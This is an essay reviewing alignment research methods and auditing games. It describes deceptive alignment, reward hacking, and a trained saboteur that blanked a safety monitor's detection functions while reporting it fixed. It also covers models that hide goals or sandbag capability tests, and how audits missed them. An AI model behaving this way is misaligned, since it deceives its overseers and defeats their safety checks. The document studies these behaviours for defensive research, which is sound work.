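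Feedback can also come too late. A laboratory could quickly confirm that leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people took decades of large-scale use to appear. The short feedback loop measured the wrong thing. Lead was known to be poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol, so researchers could have remedied this by measuring how much of it people were absorbing, without waiting for the full effects.

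The last difficulty is that people may not know what they want. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who points out that a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not how to help him decide whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society he wants. She can tell from his vote whether she persuaded him, but she has no comparable measure of whether she helped him decide well. If she used his agreement as that measure, she would be learning to persuade him again.

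Wentworth's examples show that trial and error can fail for several unrelated reasons, but his advice on what to study also depends on how much research can achieve. Suppose trial and error has a 60% chance of working for alignment, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 23%, of which 20 percentage points come from the case where trial and error fails. On these numbers, Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies. Now suppose experiments would remove a fifth of the risk in the case where trial and error works, while the same effort spent on theory would remove a hundredth of the risk in the case where it doesn't. The experiments would lower the total risk by 0.6 percentage points and the theory by 0.2.

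The theory is the better choice if it can remove more than 3% of the risk in the dangerous case. That is a small reduction, and someone who shares Wentworth's confidence in physicists could easily believe they will achieve it. But that belief is about what theorists can do, and the argument about where the danger lies doesn't support it. People also won't survive the easier futures automatically, because somebody has to carry out the trial and error.

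Other critics accept that developers may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but say they can still learn from earlier experiments. This seems right. Engineers learn a lot from testing steel before they build a bridge, even though the bridge has to hold the first time a crowd crosses it. How much AI researchers can learn in advance depends on how closely the systems they test resemble the dangerous ones.

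### Unlikely to work or certain to fail

Max Harms studies corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), he imagines an AI that is about as capable as a thousand very intelligent people working together at high speed, and roughly corrigible in situations that resemble its training. Its developers read its reasoning, inspect its internal activity, set traps for it, and control how many copies run. Harms asks how likely they would be to make it fully corrigible by improving it step by step. He and Wentworth agree that the attempt would be unwise and would probably fail, but only Wentworth is sure that it would fail.

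Harms groups Wentworth's reasons for failure into three. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in capability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the developers want or are measuring. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms describes this as thinking out loud, but it shows how much confidence Wentworth's position requires. The chance would fall below 1% only if the developers had about a one-in-five chance of avoiding each kind of failure, or if one kind were almost impossible to avoid.

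In reply, Wentworth argued that measurement is such an obstacle. Harms expected a roughly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them. But training can select only for outputs that look like the result of such a search, and faking the search may be easier than doing it. More generally, Wentworth thinks that people who use a proxy for something they can't observe directly are usually mistaken about how the two are related. The proxy is then about as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, and they would do better to ignore it. If he is right, getting closer to the real goal doesn't make a good result on a proxy task more likely.

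Harms answers with the example of a student who solves algebra problems. She might be cheating, using a few tricks, or reading the examiner's face. But the examiner can set harder problems, leave the room, or ask for an explanation, and each test she passes is some evidence that she understands algebra. Harms accepts that testing what an agent wants is harder than testing what it can do, especially if the agent knows that someone is watching. He thinks the evidence is weaker in that case but still worth having.

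Wentworth also doubts that other fields make progress despite problems of this kind. He thinks they either avoid the problems, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product, or they stall or only appear to advance. That seems too strong, and his reply doesn't survey other fields to support it. The DeepMind team, for instance, eventually noticed that its measure for sparse autoencoders was not very informative. A team can recover from a bad proxy if it has another test to compare it with, so the worrying case is when every available test misses the same thing.

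### Christiano and Alfour on what can be tested in advance

Christiano, whose point about persuasion Wentworth borrowed, is much more optimistic about feedback. In December 2022, while at the Alignment Research Center, he discussed it in a long written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

Alfour argued that the central ideas in alignment, such as "intelligence" and "corrigibility", are too large and abstract to study as they stand. Researchers need to break them into smaller parts, but people are bad at doing that without a lot of quantitative feedback, as in psychology, sociology and philosophy. People also find it hard to build feedback loops for abstract questions, or to agree on the answers. He expected this to make funding less effective, since funders can't easily tell which work is good. Christiano guessed that alignment would receive between 5% and 50%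 of total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and thought much of it would be poorly targeted.

Christiano replied that researchers could "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, and in the extreme case it might do so by seizing control from them. Christiano thought researchers could clearly measure whether a remedy was working, in a way that should carry over to the extreme case. He was less confident about deceptive alignment, the condition that leads to a treacherous turn, but thought that if it emerged at all, researchers would more likely than not be able to study it in the same way.

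Christiano disagrees with Wentworth less than it first appears. He allows for up to a 50% chance that deceptive alignment arises and researchers can't study it properly in advance. He said that it might never appear in the laboratory. He also noted that laboratory failures are less alarming than real ones, so people may not act on the evidence even when researchers have it.

Alfour worried mainly that methods that work in the laboratory will fail when AI systems change in some basic way. For example, researchers might learn to find a model's beliefs by examining its weights. If developers later deploy a system that keeps notes on the internet, some of its information will be in those notes, where the researchers aren't looking. Or if developers train a model to stop representing a concept they dislike, it might learn to represent the concept in a form that their tools can't detect.

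Christiano pointed out that researchers can test for this now by training a current model to avoid a concept and seeing whether the concept reappears in another form. He said models change how they represent information all the time, so researchers should have many such changes to study. If Alfour meant a one-time change, he needed to explain why and when it would happen. Alfour answered that the change only had to come too late for researchers to study it properly, and didn't have to coincide with the catastrophe.

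The length of the interval therefore matters. Christiano expected concern about AI to delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario. If each trial takes two weeks, three months allows about six trials in sequence and two years allows about 52. Six trials might be enough to adapt a method that mostly works, but probably not to replace one that has failed for reasons nobody understands.

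They had a similar argument about supervision. Alfour imagined that people, with help from a supervising AI, could reliably judge plans that reach one day ahead. A planning AI then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and its supervisors approve it because they can't judge plans that long. Christiano asked why the supervising AI wouldn't have improved as well. In his scheme, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same model and learn from the same data, so whatever teaches one to look further ahead should also teach the other. Alfour suggested that the planner might pick up new ways of thinking by acting in the world, but Christiano didn't think this explained why the supervisor wouldn't learn them too.

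Christiano's request for a mechanism was reasonable, because a general warning that things may change doesn't tell anyone what to test. But the request is better suited to a researcher choosing what to study than to a company deciding whether to deploy a system. Like the man with the generator, a company that can't think of a way for its safety method to fail may have overlooked one.

The most useful idea in the exchange is Christiano's rule for choosing methods, which is to look for ones that have no particular reason to break at the moment when failure becomes catastrophic. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can test on harmless models whether they understand them. If it works only while the model can't tell tests from real use, they can check that too, as they now do when they measure evaluation awareness. A method that judges a system only by its behaviour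 has an obvious reason to break at that moment, because that is when a treacherous turn would come. RLHF with human raters also does badly by this rule. Christiano acknowledged that it might work up to the level of human ability and fail only beyond it, so he and Wentworth partly agree.

### Why the field turned to experiments

Wentworth's critics instead attribute the popularity of quick experiments to changes in AI itself. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective, Richard Ngo describes a partial shift in alignment research towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. He says the shift began around the time OpenAI started, and cites the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step.

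In the critics' account, much of the early case for catastrophic risk relied on loose analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplified models of an intelligent agent. Some of these models gave the agent unlimited computing power or drew a sharp boundary between its decision-making and the rest of the world. By the mid-2010s, neural networks were succeeding at a wide range of tasks, but they didn't fit these models. They used limited computing power, researchers could examine and alter their internals, and decision theory described their behaviour poorly. Even a correct theorem about ideal agents would have been hard to apply to them. On this view, researchers turned to experiments because they finally had the right kind of system to experiment on, and their worst mistake was waiting so long to do so.

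The critics add that theory has selection effects too. Newcomers enjoy speculating about ideal agents, while experiments involve a lot of drudgery. People who joined the field because of an abstract argument may be reluctant to give it up. Some of the best-known ideas in alignment make no predictions that anyone can test before AI becomes extremely powerful, so a theorist can hold them for years without being shown to be wrong. I think this is the most serious omission in Wentworth's account.

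A funder who can't count results has to rely on things like a researcher's reputation or persuasiveness, neither of which is closely connected with the truth.

Wentworth's defenders reply that the word "alignment" has changed meaning. Experiments can show whether a chatbot has stopped insulting people, but the original question was how to build a system that could outsmart everyone and still wouldn't harm them. They also point out that experimental work now has far more people and money than theory. Even if the average experiment is more useful than the average theoretical project, the next researcher to join the field might do more good by working on theory.

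Ngo goes further and says that no widely held definition of "alignment research" currently picks out work that is robustly good for the world. If some of the field's easy successes do harm, it makes little sense to ask how many of them one hard success is worth.

The rise of neural networks supports the critics' view of which systems to study, but it is much weaker evidence about which problems in those systems deserve attention. A researcher can work on the right kind of model and still choose a question because she can answer it within a week.

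### Evidence that would change the argument

Wentworth would need to show that funders drop people who work on hard problems, and that the field loses something valuable when they do. Grant records could help test the first claim. Reviewers from both camps could rate the difficulty and importance of each funded problem before seeing any results, then compare renewal rates. If researchers on important hard problems lost funding no more often than those on easy ones, the selection model would be wrong about this field.

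It is harder to show that favouring easy problems is a loss, because with the odds used earlier, a hard success has to be worth more than eight easy ones, and there is no agreed way to compare them. The most convincing evidence would be a theoretical result that changed how developers build or test real systems, or that correctly predicted a failure experimenters had missed. Wentworth says that some physicists can make progress on the core problems, so he should expect such results from them.

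People who favour quick experiments would need to show that their results last. They could choose a remedy for reward hacking on one generation of models, predict how well it will work on the next, and publish the result either way. A run of correct predictions across large jumps in capability would be good evidence for Christiano's view. Repeated failures that nobody had predicted would support Alfour, even if researchers patched each one afterwards. Experimenters could also answer the charge of flinching by naming the assumption that makes their problem easier and setting a date to try the problem without it.

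Neither kind of evidence would settle whether a system that behaves well in every test is only waiting to misbehave. Researchers have to judge, largely by argument, whether a method has a reason to fail at the critical moment, though they can still look for feedback on the argument. Some of Wentworth's critics say that no topic has good feedback until somebody builds a way to get it. They point to ELK, which Christiano and his colleagues set out in a form that lets people propose solutions and look for counterexamples. Others reply that there may be no convenient route to the problems that matter. Both could be right, since a researcher can't know whether she is able to build a source of feedback for a problem until she has spent some time working on it without one.

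## How theoretical research finds its own errors

The people who proposed solutions to ELK and looked for counterexamples were using a method Christiano had described in *My research methodology* (2021). He argued that research on paper can move faster than experiments. An experimenter has to build a system and work out how it behaves, while a theorist can reject a proposal as soon as she thinks of one plausible way for it to fail.

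### Propose an algorithm, then try to break it

Christiano wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this usually depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out.

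He alternates between proposing an algorithm for training an AI and looking for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an egregiously misaligned system or turns out to be uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't. If he finds such a story, he rejects the algorithm, even if he thinks the story is unlikely. If he can't find one, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to spot. If he still can't find one once the algorithm is fully specified, it is ready to implement.

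Each failure story is a threat model for one algorithm, so every test in this method is targeted. But an algorithm that passed every test would help under a very wide range of threat models, which is the aim of broad research.

The method deliberately produces false negatives, rejecting even an algorithm that would work in 99 out of 100 futures if the one where it fails is plausible. Christiano accepts this because an algorithm that passes should keep working even if AI develops in a way nobody predicted. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defends the approach on similar grounds. He considers experimental work more promising overall, but worries that many experimental methods could depend on the same facts about today's systems and fail together if those facts change.

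### Three algorithms and the stories against them

Christiano's first example is training from human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show if it takes various actions. People watch and rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the AI has a better model of the world than the raters do. Some plans would gain it influence in ways that its model predicts but people can't see. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a scene more attractive than any real future. The search picks that plan because its video gets the highest rating. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew.

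An obvious fix is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, AI assistants break a hard judgement into easier parts and point out consequences that a person would miss. Debate is a similar method.

To counter these, Christiano imagined an AI that finds a very good model of the physical world by searching through an enormous number of candidates during training. The model predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on someone's computer. The search was far larger than anything the AI can do once it is running, so the assistants can't reproduce it, and nobody can divide it into parts small enough for them to check. Developers who refuse to use the model lose out to those who use it, but those who use it still face the original problem, because a plan might involve computers out of view that eventually take over the cameras.

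The third algorithm, imitative generalisation, searches for a predictive model that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, rather than accepting any model that predicts the data. The person would then use it to predict the video and to work out whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

Christiano's first story about how this proposal could fail contained a mistake. He imagined an AI that simulated the world atom by atom and had an easy way to read the video data off the simulation. A person who wanted to predict the video would need all the facts about atoms. Further facts about how the atoms relate to people or cameras would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. The person could then predict every pixel but couldn't tell whether the video showed what really happened.

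The story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in that much detail. It therefore didn't yet refute imitative generalisation. But Christiano found that he could repair the story by having the AI reason roughly about some parts of the world while still using concepts more basic than ours, or simply alien to us. The repaired story raised the same difficulty, and he judged that this version could probably happen.

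Here the method exposed an error in one of its own tests. Rejecting an algorithm is justified only if the story behind the rejection holds up. By filling in the story's details, a theorist may discover that she has rejected a good algorithm for a bad reason.

### Who decides that a story is plausible

Nobody has defined "plausible" precisely. One reader listed five standards a researcher could apply and asked Christiano where he drew the line. The standards ranged from accepting any scheme that comes with an account of how it works to demanding a written argument, based on concrete premises, that the scheme won't fail. Christiano replied that it was a spectrum and that he didn't need a firm line, because he aimed to make even the most plausible remaining failure obviously implausible.

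Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knew when a story about an algorithm failing was good enough to justify abandoning the algorithm. Christiano said he treated a story as plausible until someone showed otherwise. With a bar that low, the theorist will rarely accept a bad algorithm by dismissing a real danger, but she may reject every algorithm. If she does, she can add an assumption about the world and throw out the stories that violate it. That is sensible, but it also lets her rescue a favourite algorithm, so she should at least write the assumption down for other people to challenge.

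Shah's question also showed how long the process can take. He thought the story against amplification mainly restated an old objection more clearly, that people who each knew only one language would struggle to supervise a translation between the two languages. Christiano remembered discussing the translation example in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He attributed much of the delay to having moved to applied work in the meantime. Even so, the best-placed person in the field took roughly two years to act on an objection that was quick to state.

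Cryptography is a partial precedent. Christiano says that early researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and gradually turned them into exact definitions of security. Wei Dai, whom cryptography's record had made more pessimistic about alignment, asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano answered that when practical systems fail, theorists have usually already described the attack, or easily could have, but nobody made it a priority. Someone could check this by taking a list of broken systems and looking for earlier warnings. If he is right, failure stories are a good test, and the problem is getting people to act on them.

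### Quick to reject, slow to accept

Christiano's argument about speed applies mainly to rejection. A theorist can reject an algorithm after finding one plausible story of how it fails, but to accept it she has to believe that no such story exists, and she can't establish that by thinking of examples. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", not a proof of safety. Feedback on whether to accept an algorithm, which matters most, is therefore slow and depends on the imagination of the people looking for failures.

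In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that passed this test at 25–50%, an estimate he said came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He had felt nearly hopeless about the problem ten years earlier, and felt he had made a lot of progress since. He also thought that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one.

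That second outcome is his other "victory condition". If every algorithm fails and he can't think of new ones, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case. The account would show which further assumptions about the world any working approach has to rely on, and experimenters could then test those assumptions.

Years of successful refutations can still produce neither a workable algorithm nor a general account of why proposals fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable algorithm exists, and that if it does, each new proposal has a 3% chance of being one. After 50 failed proposals, the chance that one exists has fallen to about 18%, since 0.97^50 is about 0.22 and 0.22/(1 + 0.22) is about 0.18. The researchers have learned a lot without finding an algorithm. But if the 50 proposals were variations on five ideas,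 and all variations on the same idea succeed or fail together, the chance has only fallen to about 46%. An outsider would see 50 refutations in both cases. A general account of why the proposals failed would help distinguish them, so this second victory condition is valuable even if no algorithm is found.

An algorithm that passed would still need a great deal of applied work, and Christiano thought investment in this work would eventually exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude. For example, a theorist might show that a safe method needs only limited extra resources compared with an unsafe one, but developers would need experiments to find out whether it needs 1.01 times as many or 101 times as many. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter. He wanted theoretical and applied work to go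 on at the same time.

### Units of progress

Mark Xu describes the daily work in more detail in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, most of which came out of conversations with Christiano. In his account, a theorist forms hypotheses and tries to falsify them much as an experimenter does, except that her data are thought experiments, calculations and small made-up cases. He thinks many people instead imagine someone who sits in a room until a brilliant idea arrives. He grants that theory is harder because good feedback from the real world is difficult to get.

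Xu describes four activities. The researcher decides what she wants to happen in realistic cases, works out what that implies for very simple ones, states a general algorithm that gives the right answers in the simple cases, and looks for a case where the algorithm fails. Xu usually spends a day or two on one activity and would start to worry after about three, because the feedback comes from switching between them.

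One simple case concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Two cameras point at the place where a diamond should be, and each camera shows the diamond if it is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The researcher wants a rule for reading off from the AI's internal variables whether the diamond is really there. "Both cameras show it" is a bad rule, because someone could hack both. Now suppose that a single hack controls both cameras, so each shows the diamond if the diamond is present or the hack is on. The diamond and the hack then play the same part in the formulas, so no rule based on the formulas alone can tell which is the diamond. A researcher can reach this impossibility result on paper, and can then ask what the real situation contains that the simple case leaves out.

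A test like this works faster when the researcher has said exactly what she wants. Suppose she claims that a procedure can sort any list of n numbers in fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons. A list of four numbers that takes 16 comparisons refutes that claim, but no list could refute a claim that the procedure is "fast enough". Xu also advises against dropping an idea because of a vague feeling that it is broken, since the researcher learns more from finding the exact case that breaks it.

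Xu judges progress by whether a researcher can point to concrete examples or algorithms, which he calls "units of progress", within days or weeks. A feeling of understanding more doesn't count unless one of these supports it. This resembles the DeepMind team's time-box, but Xu's rule lets the researcher decide whether an example brings her closer to the goal, so she could find a new counterexample every week and still spend a year on a hopeless approach.

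Readers also doubted whether the pace suits other kinds of theory. One asked if "days or weeks" was right for computational complexity, or even for other alignment research. Another pointed to Darwin, who spent about a year and a half trying to explain why species change. He noticed within a few months that breeders alter animals by selecting them, but took much longer to see how selection could happen in nature. He had little to show for most of that time, and following Xu's rule might have led him to stop.

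The example shows that a strict deadline can rule out a great idea, but not how often this happens, because people remember Darwin and forget those who stayed confused for eighteen months and got nowhere. Xu presented his advice as one way of doing one type of research. It suits the design of algorithms, where a researcher can say what would count as a counterexample. Before Darwin thought of natural selection, he had nothing to test in this way.

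### The Alignment Research Center's search for a target

All of the proposals in ARC's report on ELK failed. Xu says the team had thought one of them might work, and that it learned from the failures where the main difficulties were likely to be. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

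ARC later concentrated on explaining neural networks' behavior in a mathematical form that a computer could use. Replying to a critic of this work, Hilton conceded that ARC had focused too much on the detailed properties such explanations should have. He wanted ARC to look for concrete cases that would quickly convince others or change ARC's mind.

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its methods were good enough, according to its *Competing with sampling* (2025). It now compares them with random sampling, the ordinary way to estimate how often something happens.

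Random sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate it. A tester who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate the probability of each, using about three million inputs in all, and multiply the results.

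ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about estimating a network's average output. If a tester averages the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs, her estimate has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, she needs 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, there is a "mechanistic" method that is at least as accurate in about the same time, given the network's weights and a short explanation of its structure.

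ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the method never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Someone relying on samples would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate to 1 for those hundred inputs only and keep it at 0 for the rest, unless it had an explanation of why their average should differ from 0. Developers need this kind of caution with a system that might behave well only when someone is testing it.

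ARC itself found a loophole in the first version of the principle. The "explanation" could simply state the right answer, and the method could copy it. In the revised version, the network has a second input that varies at random, and the same explanation has to support accurate estimates across that input's values. ARC was still proposing something and looking for a case that breaks it, as it had before, but the proposal was now a formula instead of an informal account.

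By the end of 2025, ARC had reported methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems. It also believed it had such a method for simple networks with random weights, supported by experiments and a proof sketch, and it had made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, describes how far the parts of the full plan have come.

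| Part of the plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights | Beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, but breaks down as the number of layers grows |
| Finding the structure that training adds | No non-trivial example that the team fully understands |
| Handling real-world inputs | A set of definite technical questions, on which the team has spent little time |
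| Deciding what behaviour to aim for | Little recent work, and no tests possible for years |
| Detecting good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | No exact statement of the problem, and mostly on hold |

Only the first part has a clear standard for success, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened it to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods of estimating the average outputs of random networks. The first round uses networks with eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide, and entrants compete for the lowest error within a fixed limit on computation. They may use sampling. According to the contest page run by AIcrowd, ARC's partner, the standard is to beat the estimate from a comparable number of sampled inputs. Outsiders can now show that ARC's best method is inferior, which nobody could do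 as clearly when the test was whether a story was plausible.

The contest's weakness is that a method could win and still be useless on a trained model, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything and has no hidden behavior to find. ARC acknowledges that random networks are only a base case and is betting that it can then adapt the methods to each step of training. Wentworth might see this as another Carol adding an assumption to make her problem easier. But ARC has at least named the assumption and said that it means to drop it, and the contest can expose a method that fails even on the easier problem. The second row of the table matters much more. The overview says that good simple examples there would be "a huge win", and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

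Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% isn't directly comparable, because it had no deadline and concerned a strategy that looked sound on paper. He thinks the plan depends on good explanations of neural networks existing, which he considers very likely, and on finding an explanation being about as easy as training the network, which he considers less likely than not.

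He calls this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is a much firmer commitment than theoretical groups usually make, but it isn't yet a stopping condition, because he doesn't say which result would count as failure. If ARC had matched sampling on deeper random networks by mid-2027 but still couldn't explain a trained one, it could reasonably describe itself as either succeeding or stuck. ARC could settle this in advance by naming a small trained network and a date by which it expects to beat sampling on it.

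### Three years without a public checkpoint

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, began a set of new research directions that relied much more on hands-on programming than its earlier work had, according to its review of that year. MIRI set no public checkpoints for this research, so outsiders had no target to measure it against.

At the end of 2020, Bourgon (2020) reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research MIRI's leaders had been most excited about had made limited progress, and that they were shifting much of their attention to finding something more promising. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as saying that these research directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their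 main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also attributes the shift to less concrete progress than MIRI expected.

MIRI's leaders did stop, and they said so in public, which many organisations avoid. They stopped because progress had been slower than they had hoped, but outsiders had no earlier statement of those hopes to compare it with, so a donor in 2018 or 2019 couldn't have known whether the work was on schedule. The problem wasn't visible in MIRI's finances either. MIRI had projected a budget of about $6.8 million for 2020, and it had enough funding at the end of that year that it didn't run a winter fundraiser.

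The directions that failed were the ones that involved more programming, so their failure was not a failure of pure theory. The publicly written-up research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism. Both are mathematical, and any mathematician willing to learn the background could look for mistakes in them. In this case, whether outsiders could check the work mattered more than whether it involved a computer.

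Outside review can partly make up for the lack of a public target. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, reviewed MIRI in 2016, but MIRI's new research directions began the following year, so the review could not have tested them. Such a review works as a checkpoint only if someone repeats it when the research changes. A group that would rather not publish its ideas could still show them to a few reviewers, tell the reviewers what it expects to achieve within a year, and let them announce whether it did.

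## Turning a threat model into a test that can be failed

A researcher who starts from a threat model can usually give outsiders a stated result to compare her research with, which MIRI's donors didn't have. She works out how a dangerous model would behave, trains a model to behave that way, and asks colleagues to find it without telling them which model it is. If they can't, she learns within days or weeks that their methods aren't good enough.

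### Planting a saboteur

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build the next ones by having them write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. A model that wanted to undermine this work could insert bugs or design bad experiments, making the next model less safe. Anthropic has argued that its current models are unlikely to be doing this, citing its pre-release audits as evidence. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit would detect a saboteur.

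Under this threat model, an auditor could look for a model that deletes data, breaks code or gives unhelpful answers when it works for Anthropic, but mostly behaves normally elsewhere. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to behave this way, two on examples of subtle sabotage and one on examples of blatant sabotage. It also prepared two benign versions.

Before the audit, the team checked that the training had worked. On Anthropic tasks held back from training, all three saboteurs sometimes committed clear sabotage, while the benign models never did. Without this check, an auditor's failure to find sabotage could have meant that the model had not learned to sabotage.

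An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so the score alone is only moderate evidence. The conversations he found are much more convincing. In one, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem.

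The automated agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them, because even the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. This result shows which step of the audit needs repair.

The sabotaging models were not trained to hide their sabotage, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. An audit that missed them would therefore be nearly worthless, but even one that caught them could still miss a model that sabotages rarely, or only when it detects no monitoring.

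### The first auditing game

This kind of experiment is called an auditing game. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed it in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting the graders' biases. They also trained it to keep this goal secret. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it, and the paper reported that three succeeded.

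Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help because they now know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to keep recruiting new ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoided this problem by having an AI investigator play the game, since it can start afresh as often as researchers like.

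The investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the runs had failed independently and that agent had always recognised a correct answer, four runs would have reached about 42%, and ten would have reached 75%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the investigators tended to fixate on their early guesses, since additional runs add little if they fixate on the same wrong ones.

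The auditors' access also matters. To win, the AI investigator relied on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. As described earlier, DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar reservation about the human game. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog later published an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and simple methods that used only its outputs failed to uncover the goal. Nobody ran a full game on that copy, so this doesn't show that a determined team would fail. But a win with full access is weak evidence that an outside auditor who can only talk to the model would also succeed.

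### A game the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They started from the threat of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few.

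The red team trained five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability, which an evaluator of a real model couldn't do. Under the rules, each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The benign models could have strange habits but could lose no more than five points.

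The organisers also set the conditions for winning. The blue team, which didn't know how any of the models had been trained, had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% for each benign one. It also had to give evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Without the limit on benign models, the blue team could have won by accusing every model.

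The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them. It classified one of the five correctly: it missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The blue team clearly lost by the standard set in advance.

In the game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. But the same training improved some of the benign models too, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure what a model can do can still give every model this training first, without knowing which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now.

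They add that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. In other respects, their models may have been harder to catch than real sandbagging models, because a red team designed them to fool investigators. Ten models (including those from a trial game) and one blue team are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Fair and unfair model organisms

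A detector can look good because the model organism is easy to detect. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour was implanted in two ways, and the models were trained in two ways not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

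The investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second AI system write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, for which the success rate was above 80%. The gain was modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when they had also received the stronger training against confession. A developer who tried the tool only on models trained on documents would greatly overestimate how well it works.

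The scoring was also generous, because the investigator could make ten predictions and a run counted as a success if any one of them was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools when the researchers know the answer, but someone auditing a real model would still have to find out which of the ten, if any, was true.

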